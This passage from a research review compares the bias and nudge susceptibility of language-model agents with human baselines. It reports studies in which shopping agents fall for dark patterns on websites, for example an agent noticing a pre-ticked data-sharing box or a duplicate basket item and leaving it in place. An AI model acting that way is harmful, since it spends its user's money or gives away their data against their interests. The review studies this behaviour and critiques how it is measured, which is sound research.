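Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got similar averages, from −0.01 to 0.08. They emphasized the spread of effects more than the average. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the true effects lie within about 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges work very well and others backfire.

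Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired. We can't tell which is true from the published results alone.

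This objection is good, and it makes the corrected average much less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Replication Index's alternative figures are less convincing. It calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 under the model that gave −0.01. But the positive part of any distribution has a positive average. For example, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages 0.40. The 0.44 therefore mostly reflects how widely the effects vary, and somebody choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

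Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, limits the selective reporting that these corrections try to undo. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an average effect of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers incentives and training as well as nudges. It combined 269 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.063 after correction, which is small but clearly above zero.

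The best way to avoid publication bias is to obtain every trial that an organisation ran. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) did this for two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments, which gave it 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in studies from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

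The academic average also falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points when a single doubtful paper is left out, as Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) showed in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the blog Data Colada. They consider such averages meaningless anyway, because the averages combine results that nobody can sensibly compare. This is the more serious problem for a benchmark. A model that shifts by 4 points is less susceptible than people by the academic average and nearly three times as susceptible by the government one, but neither average measures how people respond to the nudge the model faced.

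Of all nudges, defaults have the strongest case for a stable effect on people. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives them an average d of 0.58, though from only 14 estimates and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. In one study that Szaszi and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, the same default had a significant effect in 10 of 11 groups of participants, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. Defaults can also backfire, as when a clinic mailed people pre-booked colonoscopy appointments and fewer came than when people had to book their own. It is safe to expect a default to influence people in most cases, but a model's score should be compared with the human result for the same default.

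### Conditioning in people and animals

Pavlov's basic result is well established, but later findings that theorists built on it are less secure. The most important is blocking, in which a new signal fails to gain strength when another signal already predicts the event. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes the usual test in people. Participants first learn that food A causes an allergic reaction. Then they see the reaction follow A and B eaten together and, on other trials, C and D eaten together. They tend to rate B as a less likely cause than C or D, although the reaction followed all three equally often.

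In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to find blocking. The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that many of them had used signals of the same kind, such as two lights. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* summarizes his argument that three current theories predict weak blocking or none when signals are similar. That study also found no blocking in healthy adults who learned to navigate a virtual maze by sight. Maes and colleagues maintained that their failures were meaningful. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) then raised further objections, including their reliance on a single control procedure and on repeated test trials.

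Even if the critics are right about every detail, blocking is hard to use as a benchmark if it disappears when the signals are too similar or the control is different. The effect can also be very small in people. In an allergy task with 200 participants, *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* reports an average allergy estimate of 0.55 for blocked foods and 0.61 for the comparison foods, a d of 0.15. An experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. In tests on language models, the signals are usually all words, so they may be about as similar as Soto's two lights. A model's failure to show blocking would therefore not clearly set it apart from people or animals.

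Researchers also dispute whether people can be conditioned without noticing the pairing. In a typical experiment, one picture comes before a mild electric shock and another never does, and the experimenter measures how much the participant sweats in response to each. Lovibond and Shanks reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found little convincing support for learning without awareness. Many studies that seemed to show it had used poor tests of awareness, so participants classed as unaware may have noticed the pairing. In 2020, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed fear-conditioning experiments that had tried to hide the pairing. Studies with better methods were less likely to report learning without awareness.

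These reviews weaken a common objection to conditioning tests on models, though they don't prove that unaware conditioning never happens. According to the objection, a model that reads ten pairings in its prompt merely works out the rule, whereas a person acquires an automatic reaction. If people usually respond only after they have noticed the rule, the two cases differ less than the objection suggests. The human baseline would then also depend on how many participants noticed the rule, so experimenters should ask participants whether they did, and should ask the model to state the rule.

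### Why 500 answers are not 500 people

Even a perfectly reliable human result can be compared with the wrong number from a model. If an experimenter asks one model a question 500 times with a cue and 500 times without it, the answers show very precisely how the cue affects that model with that wording. But the spread of those answers reflects only the randomness of the model's output, so it is not comparable to the spread among 500 people, which would reflect how widely people differ.

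Asking a model one anchoring question 500 times also doesn't show how much an anchor would sway its answer to a different question, and differences between questions probably matter most. In Many Labs, Klein and colleagues found that differences between the effects they tested accounted for about 75% of the variation in effect sizes, while differences between samples accounted for only about 0.5%. Even within anchoring, the effect was twice as large when people estimated the number of babies born per day in the United States as when they estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York.

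The cost of using one wording can be calculated. Let W be the number of wordings and R the number of answers per wording in each condition, and let σ be the standard deviation of the cue's true effect across wordings. If response rates are near 50%, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{0.5}{WR}}$$

Suppose that σ, the standard deviation of the effect across wordings, is 12 percentage points. One wording with 500 answers per condition gives a standard error of 12.4 points, and even a million answers would only reduce it to 12. Spreading the 500 answers over fifty wordings, with 10 answers each, gives a standard error of 3.6 points. That result still describes only one model. A claim about language models in general requires testing several, preferably from different developers, because models that share training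 data or derive from the same earlier model are not independent.

Human results can be unreliable when too few people are tested. ImplicitMemBench, a test of implicit memory in language models, takes its human baseline from five people. With a group of that size, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

Cohen's d can also mislead, because it divides the difference between groups by the spread of scores. The largest effect among the nudge studies, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Replication Index traced the number to the way the researchers had measured eating. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, so the scores varied very little. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

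Models often give nearly identical answers to a repeated question, which can inflate d (the shift divided by the standard deviation) in any test that reports it. If an anchor moves people's estimates by 20 units and their standard deviation is 25, d is 0.8. If it moves a model's estimates by 5 units and their standard deviation is 1, d is 5. The model's d is about six times as large even though its estimates moved only a quarter as far. Reporting the shift in the original units, 20 for people and 5 for the model, avoids the problem.

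## Experiments that give people and models the same choices

Shifts are easiest to compare in their original units when people and models do the same task. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly on choices that an agent might make for its user. The experiment with the clearest rules is a game about prizes hidden in baskets.

### The basket game

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed the game for a 2023 study of nudges in people. The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. The prizes have known values, which always add up to 30 points. Each cell contains a number from 0 to 10, the count of that prize in that basket, and all the cells start out hidden. The player can pay to reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. If $v_k$ is the value of prize $k$, $b_k$ is its count in the chosen basket, and the player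 has revealed $n$ cells at $c$ points each, then

$$\text{payoff} = \sum_k v_k\,b_k - c\,n$$

In one game, the five prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A basket with seven of the 17-point prize gets 119 points from that row, while the first row can never add more than 10. A good player looks at the 17-point row first and stops when another look is unlikely to gain more points than it deducts. Baskets hold about 5 of each prize on average, so picking blindly earns about 150 points, while the best strategy earns about 184.

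Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave the game to eight language models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. A later version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), appeared in a journal in June 2026 and covered 14 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The human results come from Callaway and colleagues' participants, who played games with the same prizes, baskets and costs.

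In some games, the player could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and play on. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% in games without the offer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini took it 99% of the time. The stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

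Without the offer, most models chose the same basket about half the time. The default therefore raised that share by roughly 49 percentage points for a fully compliant model, compared with 37 points for people. The gap is wider in log-odds, where a rise from 51% to 99% is an increase of 4.6, more than twice the increase of 2.0 for people.

Suggestions produced larger gaps between people and models. The game recommended a random basket and revealed its highest count for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and eight of the 14 models took it significantly more often. In other games, an extra basket appeared after the player made a provisional choice. People switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42 to 77% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3 Mini only 7%.

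Cherep and colleagues treat these low rates as hypersensitivity in the opposite direction, because the models reacted so strongly to the timing. That reading is fair for o3 Mini, which took early suggestions more often than people did. But the human rate is not the correct rate. The late basket is as random as the other five, so it is the best one in a sixth of games, or 17%. A player who could see every cell would switch that often, and Gemini's 13% is closer to 17% than people's 25% is. Players who have seen only a few cells may have good reasons to switch more or less often, so their switching should be judged by its effect on their earnings.

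The human rate of late switching also changed between the two versions of the study. It was 34% in the 2025 preprint, which also used Callaway and colleagues' data. The two versions used different statistical models, which may explain the 9-point difference, but a shift that large makes the 12-point gap between people and Gemini hard to interpret.

The last of these nudges, highlighting, reduced the points needed to reveal each cell in one row from 3 to 1. Cherep and colleagues count the highlight as misleading whenever another prize is worth more. People started with the highlighted row in 57% of such games, and most models did so in 83 to 100%.

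Some of those starts were probably sensible. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, and the 13-point row is the cheap one. Reading all five of its cells costs 5 points instead of 15 and is nearly as informative as reading the 16-point row. If the cheap row is the 1-point prize, reading it is a waste, because it can hardly change which basket is best. The "misleading" games include both situations, so the models' high rates overstate how often they made mistakes. A price cut of two-thirds also gives the models a real incentive, which a nudge is not supposed to do.

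### When following a nudge pays

The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their values. It was usually a good choice, since counting prizes works well when their values are similar, though it works poorly when one prize is worth far more than the rest. People earned about 161 points on average without the offer and 175 with it.

Four of the models in the preprint did even better by accepting defaults. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each averaged 179.54 points when there was a default. We would expect identical scores if all four accepted every default without spending points to look at anything. GPT-4o Mini had earned 143 points without the offer, less than a player who picks blindly, so the default raised its score by about 37 points. It then scored slightly higher than people, though the difference was not significant. At the start, people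 were no better than the models at telling good defaults from bad ones. They accepted less often than most models, but about equally often whether or not the default was the best basket.

Early suggestions had the opposite effect on earnings. People earned 171 points without a suggestion and 172 with an early one. GPT-4o also earned 171 without one, but no model in the preprint averaged more than 159 with an early suggestion, so early suggestions lowered GPT-4o's earnings by at least 12 points.

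Even here, a single acceptance may be reasonable, and acceptance rates don't separate reasonable acceptances from unreasonable ones. In one game the two prizes were worth 19 and 11 points, and the suggestion showed that basket 6 had eight of the 19-point prize. Those eight were worth 152 points, more than the total in an average basket, so a player could take basket 6 without looking further. If the eight had been of the 11-point prize, they would have been worth only 88 points, and the player should have looked further.

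A better test of judgement varies how useful the cue is. Cherep and colleagues opened six cells for free at the start of each game. Three were always random, and the other three were random, extreme (far from 5), or chosen by a mathematical model of human search to help people most. As the cells became more useful, people's earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points. GPT-5 responded to this nudge as one would want, and its earnings rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini, which accepted every default, gained nothing from the better information and stayed between 130 and 138.

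The models often searched in odd ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing anything, and GPT-4o Mini often paid to open whole rows or columns. Telling models to think step by step, or showing them games that people had played, did little to reduce their response to nudges. Cherep told the psychology news site PsyPost, in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), that differences in strategy were often larger than differences in outcome. In the games with defaults, GPT-4o Mini would have rated as highly as people if judged only on earnings. But shops choose defaults that benefit themselves, and a model that accepted all of them would do badly. The game would be a better safety test if it also included defaults chosen to benefit someone other than the player.

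### What more reasoning changes

Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it acts, and this setting made a large difference in the basket game. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took it less often than people did. The models had more trouble resisting early suggestions, and GPT-5 still took 60% of them at low effort. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often at medium effort than at low.

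The improvement was expensive. In the games with defaults, Cherep and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Even perfect reasoning could add only about 4 points in those games, because accepting every default already earned about 180 of the 184 available. Reasoning would help more when the defaults are bad for the user, but an agent would have to do some reasoning to find out whether they are.

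An experiment with newer models suggests that reasoning protects against some nudges but not others. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2021 experiment in which people shopped for groceries online. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company, with reasoning either off or high. Each of the 3,600 agents bought six products. A third saw no nudge, a third found a product already selected, and a third saw a social influence cue.

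Both nudges worked. On average, high reasoning made the default less effective, mainly in the larger models, and social influence more effective, mainly in the smaller ones. A plausible explanation is that a product's popularity is a reason to buy it, and more reasoning gives that reason more influence, whereas a preselected box offers no argument to consider. Giving popularity some weight is sensible if the product really is popular, but a website can make up the claim. The study did not test new human shoppers, so it can't show whether these models are more or less susceptible than people on the same pages.

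Some new systems, called decision models, choose among options without generating text or visible reasoning, which makes them fast and cheap to run. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and Halimeh (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, ran the grocery experiment on three of them. The models chose the target product 47 to 49% of the time without a nudge, 75 to 96% with social influence, and 97.5 to 99.9% when it was preselected. They were about as compliant as GPT-4o was in the basket game, and companies may well prefer them for large numbers of small purchases.

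### Dark patterns on websites

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) provides the human comparison that TrickyArena lacked. It has 700 web tasks with one dark pattern each, 600 on websites generated with language models and 100 on saved copies of real sites. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that has preselected premium delivery. The generated tasks also came in a version without the dark pattern. Agents completed at least 98.7% of those and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns must have caused nearly all the failures and unwanted results in the original versions.

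The 200 human participants fell for the pattern in 31.0% of tasks on generated sites and 33.4% on real ones. On the generated sites, four agents with simple control software, running on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, fell for it in 71 to 79% of tasks. The two more developed agents fell for it in 68% and 60%. On real sites, the six agents' rates ranged from 55% to 71%. The gap between people and agents varied a lot with the kind of pattern.

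| Dark pattern on generated sites | People fell for it | Agents fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (extras added without asking) | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency (countdowns, "almost gone") | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection (confusing words or layout) | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof (claims about other buyers) | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Obstruction (barriers to the cheaper or safer choice) | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
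| Forced action (unwanted steps that seem compulsory) | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

People did badly on sneaking, and the agent running on o3 did slightly better. The widest gap was on social proof. Some of these failures did no obvious damage. In one task, two air fryers both cost $882.90, and the agent chose one because of a false discount from $1,669.99. Its user would have paid the same for the other.

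Cuvin and colleagues also report that more reasoning made an agent easier to trick. When they raised the reasoning limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 tokens (words or word fragments) to 16,384, it fell for dark patterns about 71% of the time, up from about 38%. In one example, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B". With the low limit, the model treated the pop-up as marketing, closed it and bought something else. With the high limit, it also closed the pop-up but later treated the promotion as a possible sign of quality and bought B.

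The overall rise is less convincing than the example. With the low limit, the agent completed only 16% of the tasks. That leaves at least 45% of runs in which it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. With the high limit, that share may have been as low as 2%. So part of the increase may come from the agent getting far enough to encounter the trick in more runs, as with Agent-E in TrickyArena. In the same experiment with o3, the rate barely changed, from 67% at low effort to 70% at high effort.

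When a second model looked for dark patterns and warned the agent, the patterns' success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71% to 39%. Putting definitions and examples in the prompt only lowered it to 60%. The 39% rate is still higher than the rate for people, who had no warning.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap. The study inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites, including those of Amazon and Starbucks, and tested 29 people and five agents. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents avoided 62.4 to 68.3%, with no statistically detectable difference between them. People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies, but GPT-5 fell for 71% in DECEPTICON and 32% in SusBench.

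The choice of tricks probably explains much of this difference. SusBench includes several tricks that nearly everybody avoided, such as making a "No, thanks" button less prominent than the alternative. In its published example of fake social proof, the claim promotes a free trial that the task doesn't require, and agents avoided fake social proof at least 92% of the time. In DECEPTICON, social proof can influence which product an agent chooses when it has to buy something. Agents seem to ignore a false claim fairly well when it is irrelevant to the task and much less well when it could help them choose. The two studies also used different control software for GPT-5, so the tricks may not explain the whole difference.

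SusBench is also too small to show that people and agents are equally susceptible. People unticked preselected options 44% of the time, and the Gemini agent 13% of the time. The 31-point gap has a standard error of about 10, so it would be significant on its own, but it wasn't after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Different reasons for the same failure

People and agents can fall for the same dark pattern for different reasons. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents and 22 people. They recorded the agents' stated reasons for each action and interviewed the people after each task.

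Agents often noticed a problem and left it alone because fixing it wasn't part of the task. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal data was already ticked, and concluded that they didn't need to touch it. On another site that secretly added a second item to the basket, Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and paid for it. About 70% of people noticed the extra item and removed it. People's failures came mostly from habit and haste. Several said they only scanned a page for whatever stood out, and some created an account they didn't need because websites usually ask for one.

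Successes could be misleading too. GPT-4o avoided an emotionally worded sales pitch by picking the first item at a reasonable price, without mentioning the pitch. If the shop had listed the promoted item first, GPT-4o might have picked that item by the same habit. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match what caused its action. But the findings about the ticked box and the duplicate item don't depend much on the explanations, since the agents' actions were wrong in both cases.

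These differences affect the choice of remedy. A clearer page or more time may help a shopper in a hurry, but an agent that has already seen the ticked box needs an instruction or training to check for unwanted extras.

Tang and colleagues also tested people supervising an agent. Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious of the six agents, doing the other eight. While watching, they could stop the task or let the recording continue. Averaged over the 16 patterns, avoidance was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising Operator. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten patterns, the same for four and lower for two.

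Operator paused to ask its user in five of the tasks, which contained the five patterns that people working alone avoided least. Asking helps only if the user then chooses well. Supervisors avoided a harmful default 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone, but they avoided unnecessary registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

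Some of the benefit came from supervisors stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern, but stopping that often in real use would prevent many purchases. Supervisors also reported noticing fewer tricks than people working alone, because they looked mainly at the items the agent had picked. Watching a recording is easier than correcting a live agent, so the 85% may not carry over to real use.

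### A persuasive line under a product

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers more models than the other studies here and tests the effect of a single sentence of sales talk. It introduces ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent reads them. An agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add the better one to its basket. In two-thirds of the trials, one product had an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" Seventeen models each faced 1,500 trials, made from 50 pairs of products, ten lines and three conditions (no line, or a line on either product). Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same trials.

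The extra line raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. A higher rating raised it by 5 and a lower price by 9.4, but neither effect was statistically significant. Ratings affected models' choices far more, by as much as 81 points for o4 Mini.

The extra line moved nine of the 17 models, including o3 (7.7 points) and GPT-5 Mini (8.8), less than it moved people, although Cherep and colleagues describe the models' biases as larger than people's on every dimension. It moved others much more, such as Claude Sonnet 4 (37.2). The average over all 17 is about 15 points.

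The study's most striking results come from trials that only the models took. When the two products had the same rating and price, the line moved GPT-4o by 62 points and GPT-5 by 53, compared with 31 and 13 in the original trials. The effect grew because even a weak recommendation can settle the choice when nothing else separates the products. The same might be true of people, but they saw only the original pairs, so GPT-4o's 62 points shouldn't be compared with the 9.9 points for people.

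It is also questionable to call all of this bias. A higher rating, a lower price or a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer is a good reason to choose between similar products. The most effective line said that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which is useful evidence if true. But the order in which an agent opens two tabs is no evidence of which product is better, and it made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 points more likely to choose the product it saw first. People's preference for the first product was 4 points and not significant. Order is therefore the clearest case in ABxLab of a model being much more erratic than people, although the direction and size of the effect varied widely among models.

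### How well the conditions matched

All these experiments gave people and models similar tasks, but people and models can take similar instructions differently. A person choosing between two kettles has tastes and some idea of what they want the kettle for. The agents in ABxLab were choosing for a user they knew nothing about, so they had little information beyond what was on the page. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the recommendations had almost no effect, and when told that the user valued them highly, the models followed them almost every time. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from how little the models knew about the user. To check, researchers could ask people to shop for a stranger, or give the agents a description of each participant's tastes.

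The human participants had weak incentives. In the basket game, 30 points were worth one cent, so the default's 14-point benefit came to less than half a cent per game. A participant who averaged 175 points over all 32 games would have earned $1.87 from points. With so little at stake, accepting a default just to finish sooner can be sensible. In DECEPTICON, participants earned $15 an hour whether or not they fell for anything, and nobody had to pay for the premium delivery. Tang and colleagues gave participants fictional personal details, so unticking a box protected no real privacy. These conditions probably made people more careless than they would be with their own money and data, which is consistent with Franzen and Mader's finding that one-franc payments reduced conformity. If so, the true gap between people and agents is wider than these studies found.

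Differences in format are harder to correct because they can favour either people or models. Callaway and colleagues' participants clicked on a grid, while the models read a text table and called functions. On websites, the format can matter more than whether the shopper is a person or a model. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two setups, one with only screenshots and one that also supplied a list of the page's buttons and links.

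| Share of dark patterns avoided | People | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only | Claude Sonnet 4, with page elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisements | 86% | 66% | 93% |
| Disguised advertisements | 60% | 84% | 47% |

The list helped the agent find close buttons that were nearly invisible on the screen. But it could also separate a fake button from the small word "Advertisement" above it, which Guo and colleagues think made the fakes more convincing. So whether the same model does better or worse than people at each task depends on what its software shows it. Researchers who publish a rate for "Claude Sonnet 4" should state which setup they used, and a fair comparison would use the one that customers will run.

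Suspicion could bias the human results in the opposite direction from weak incentives, because participants who guess the purpose of a study will look out for tricks and seem more careful than people normally are. The basket game has little of this problem, because it involves no deception. Tang and colleagues did not mention dark patterns beforehand, but after each task they asked participants whether they had noticed manipulative features. This gave participants good reason to look for them from the second task on, whereas the agents had no such hint. Guo and colleagues took more care, interviewing participants only at the end, and 25 of the 29 believed that the dark patterns came from the websites.

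Cuvin and colleagues don't mention such a check when describing their human study, so suspicion might explain part of DECEPTICON's gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Unsuspecting people would have to fall for more than twice as many patterns as DECEPTICON's participants did to do as badly as the four simplest agents. Most of the people in SusBench suspected nothing, yet as a group they fell for about the same share of patterns as DECEPTICON's participants.

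## Bias tests run on models alone

Experiments that include people are slow and expensive, so many bias scores for language models come from tests given only to models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave each of 20 models 30,000 pairs of questions and spent $793.55 on model access.

### One anchoring question, from template to score

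Malberg and colleagues covered 30 biases that often come up in management research. For each bias they wrote two versions of a question, with gaps for the details. The anchoring question casts the model as a manager who has to choose what percentage of a resource to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.

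GPT-4o used 200 short descriptions of business decisions to fill most of the gaps. In one case, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company had to set a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. A separate number generator supplied the anchor, 87. The tested model answered the plain question in one conversation and, in another, a version that first asked whether it would allocate more than 87%.

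A formula then turns the two answers into a score between −1 and 1. It measures each answer's distance from a reference point, and for anchoring the natural reference point is the anchor. If $a_1$ is the plain answer, $a_2$ the answer after the anchor, and $y$ the anchor, the formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{|a_1-y| - |a_2-y|}{\max(|a_1-y|,\ |a_2-y|)}$$

Suppose a model allocates 30% in the plain version and 60% after reading the anchor. The answer's distance from 87 falls from 57 to 27, so the score is 30/57, or 0.53. A score of 0 means the anchor brought the answer no closer to 87, and a negative score means the answer moved further away.

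The score is relative, so a smaller shift can score higher than a larger one. A model that moves from 80% to 90% reduces its distance to the anchor from 7 points to 3 and scores 0.57, slightly more than the model that moved by 30 points. Calculating how much money an anchor would redirect therefore requires the two answers as well as the score.

The 20 models averaged 0.39 for anchoring. Claude 3 Haiku scored highest (0.67), GPT-4o scored 0.60, and WizardLM-2 7B was the only model below zero (−0.05). Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked answers at random. It averaged 0.00 because its moves towards and away from the anchor cancelled out, so the models' positive average is good evidence that the anchor affected them.

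It is less clear that the models made a mistake, because the question has no correct answer and they know almost nothing about the company. Somebody who asks a manager about spending more than 87% may have a reason for mentioning that number, whereas the number in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment came from a wheel of fortune.

Malberg and colleagues compare the models' overall bias using a different measure, which averages the size of the scores and ignores their direction. The models range from 0.32 to 0.41, but the random program scores worst, at 0.54. A model can therefore rank badly because its answers to similar questions are inconsistent, even if no cue shifts them in a particular direction. A weak model can also rank well. Llama 3.2 1B has one of the lowest figures, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

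Models can also show opposite biases in two tests that seem to measure the same thing. In Malberg and colleagues' test of status quo bias, models on average clearly preferred the option to change. But several of the same models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted the default every time in the basket game. So we can't infer from a low "status quo" score that a model will reject a shop's preselected warranty.

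### What a percentage means without people

Knipper and colleagues tested more models than Malberg and colleagues but did not include a version of each question without the cue. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios. A program filled each one with 25 sets of details and produced five versions with increasingly detailed instructions, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Knipper and colleagues ran these on 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected about 2.8 million answers. The number of scenarios, only 20 to 40 for each bias, limits how far the results generalize.

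Averaged over all eight biases, the share of "biased" answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models tested. The share also differed widely between biases. GPT-4.1, whose average was almost the same as o4-mini's, gave the biased answer in under 1% of confirmation bias prompts and in 47% of representativeness prompts.

High percentages may partly reflect guessing. In one published example, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of the patients survive, and Knipper and colleagues count choosing the second as framing bias. A model that can't do the subtraction and guesses will look biased half the time. In another, people start laughing as you enter a room, and the model must say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad"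 count as biased, so a model that guesses will look biased 67% of the time. A very small model's result of 57.3% could therefore be mostly due to poor comprehension of the questions.

The surgeon question could easily include a control in which the same model chooses between success rates of 89% and 83%. Only the additional errors in the original version would then count as framing effects.

Some of the answers that count as biased are also reasonable. In the published example of representativeness bias, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues treat the two as equally likely to be the therapist, so a model that picks the person in the shirt is biased. But clothes are evidence. Suppose that 30% of electricians and 2% of therapists would turn up in overalls. Given that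 exactly one of the two is wearing them, the odds that it is the electrician are

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.98}{0.02 \times 0.70} = 21$$

to one. Models gave the "biased" answer in about 53% of representativeness prompts, more than for any other bias, and at least some of those answers may have been the best ones available.

Malberg and colleagues' test of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, has a similar problem. The model can take a certain gain, say 100 coins, or a gamble with equal chances of losing 100 and of winning a larger amount. They describe the gamble as more profitable on average but require only that the win be more than twice the certain gain. A win of 250 makes the gamble worth 75 coins on average, and the win must be more than 300 for the gamble to be worth more than the certain 100. If the test set includes wins between 200 and 300, it penalizes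 models for making the more profitable choice.

o4-mini's 17.8% means that it gave an answer on the psychologists' list of biased answers to about one prompt in six. It would look easily swayed if people gave such answers 10% of the time, but robust if they did so 60% of the time. Human results for the classic problems can't be used to find the human rate, because the scenarios are new.

The scores are more useful for comparing models with each other, since every model faced the same prompts. Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer in 40% of framing prompts, compared with 18% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size. The effects of the instructions can also be measured without a human baseline. With the least detailed instructions, models gave biased answers in 28% of availability prompts, in which a vivid example such as a friend's story about an emergency landing might distort a judgement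 of risk. More detailed instructions reduced that to 13%. But when the prompt added some context and restated the task, models more often blamed a person's character for behaviour that might have had another cause (42% of answers, up from 33%).

### Looking for the bias inside the model

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused Malberg and colleagues' questions for one of four families of bias and took questions for the other three from existing test sets. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released in 2024. The order of the options had the largest effects. When the models compared two items, 30 to 66% of their choices depended on which item came first. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected from random choice.

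For judgement biases such as anchoring, the average shift between the plain question and the version with the cue was between −2.7 and −7.7 percentage points. These averages are hard to interpret because an anchor above the model's plain answer should raise the answer and one below should lower it. A simple average can therefore be close to zero even if every anchor works.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the biases in the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts that differed in a short piece of advice, which either encouraged a mental shortcut or warned against it. A simple classifier identified the kind of advice from this activity with an average accuracy of 97.8%. This shows that the advice affects the models' activity, but the classifier may be detecting the words of the warning rather than a bias. Huang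 and colleagues had found this problem in their first design, and the new prompts reduce but don't eliminate it.

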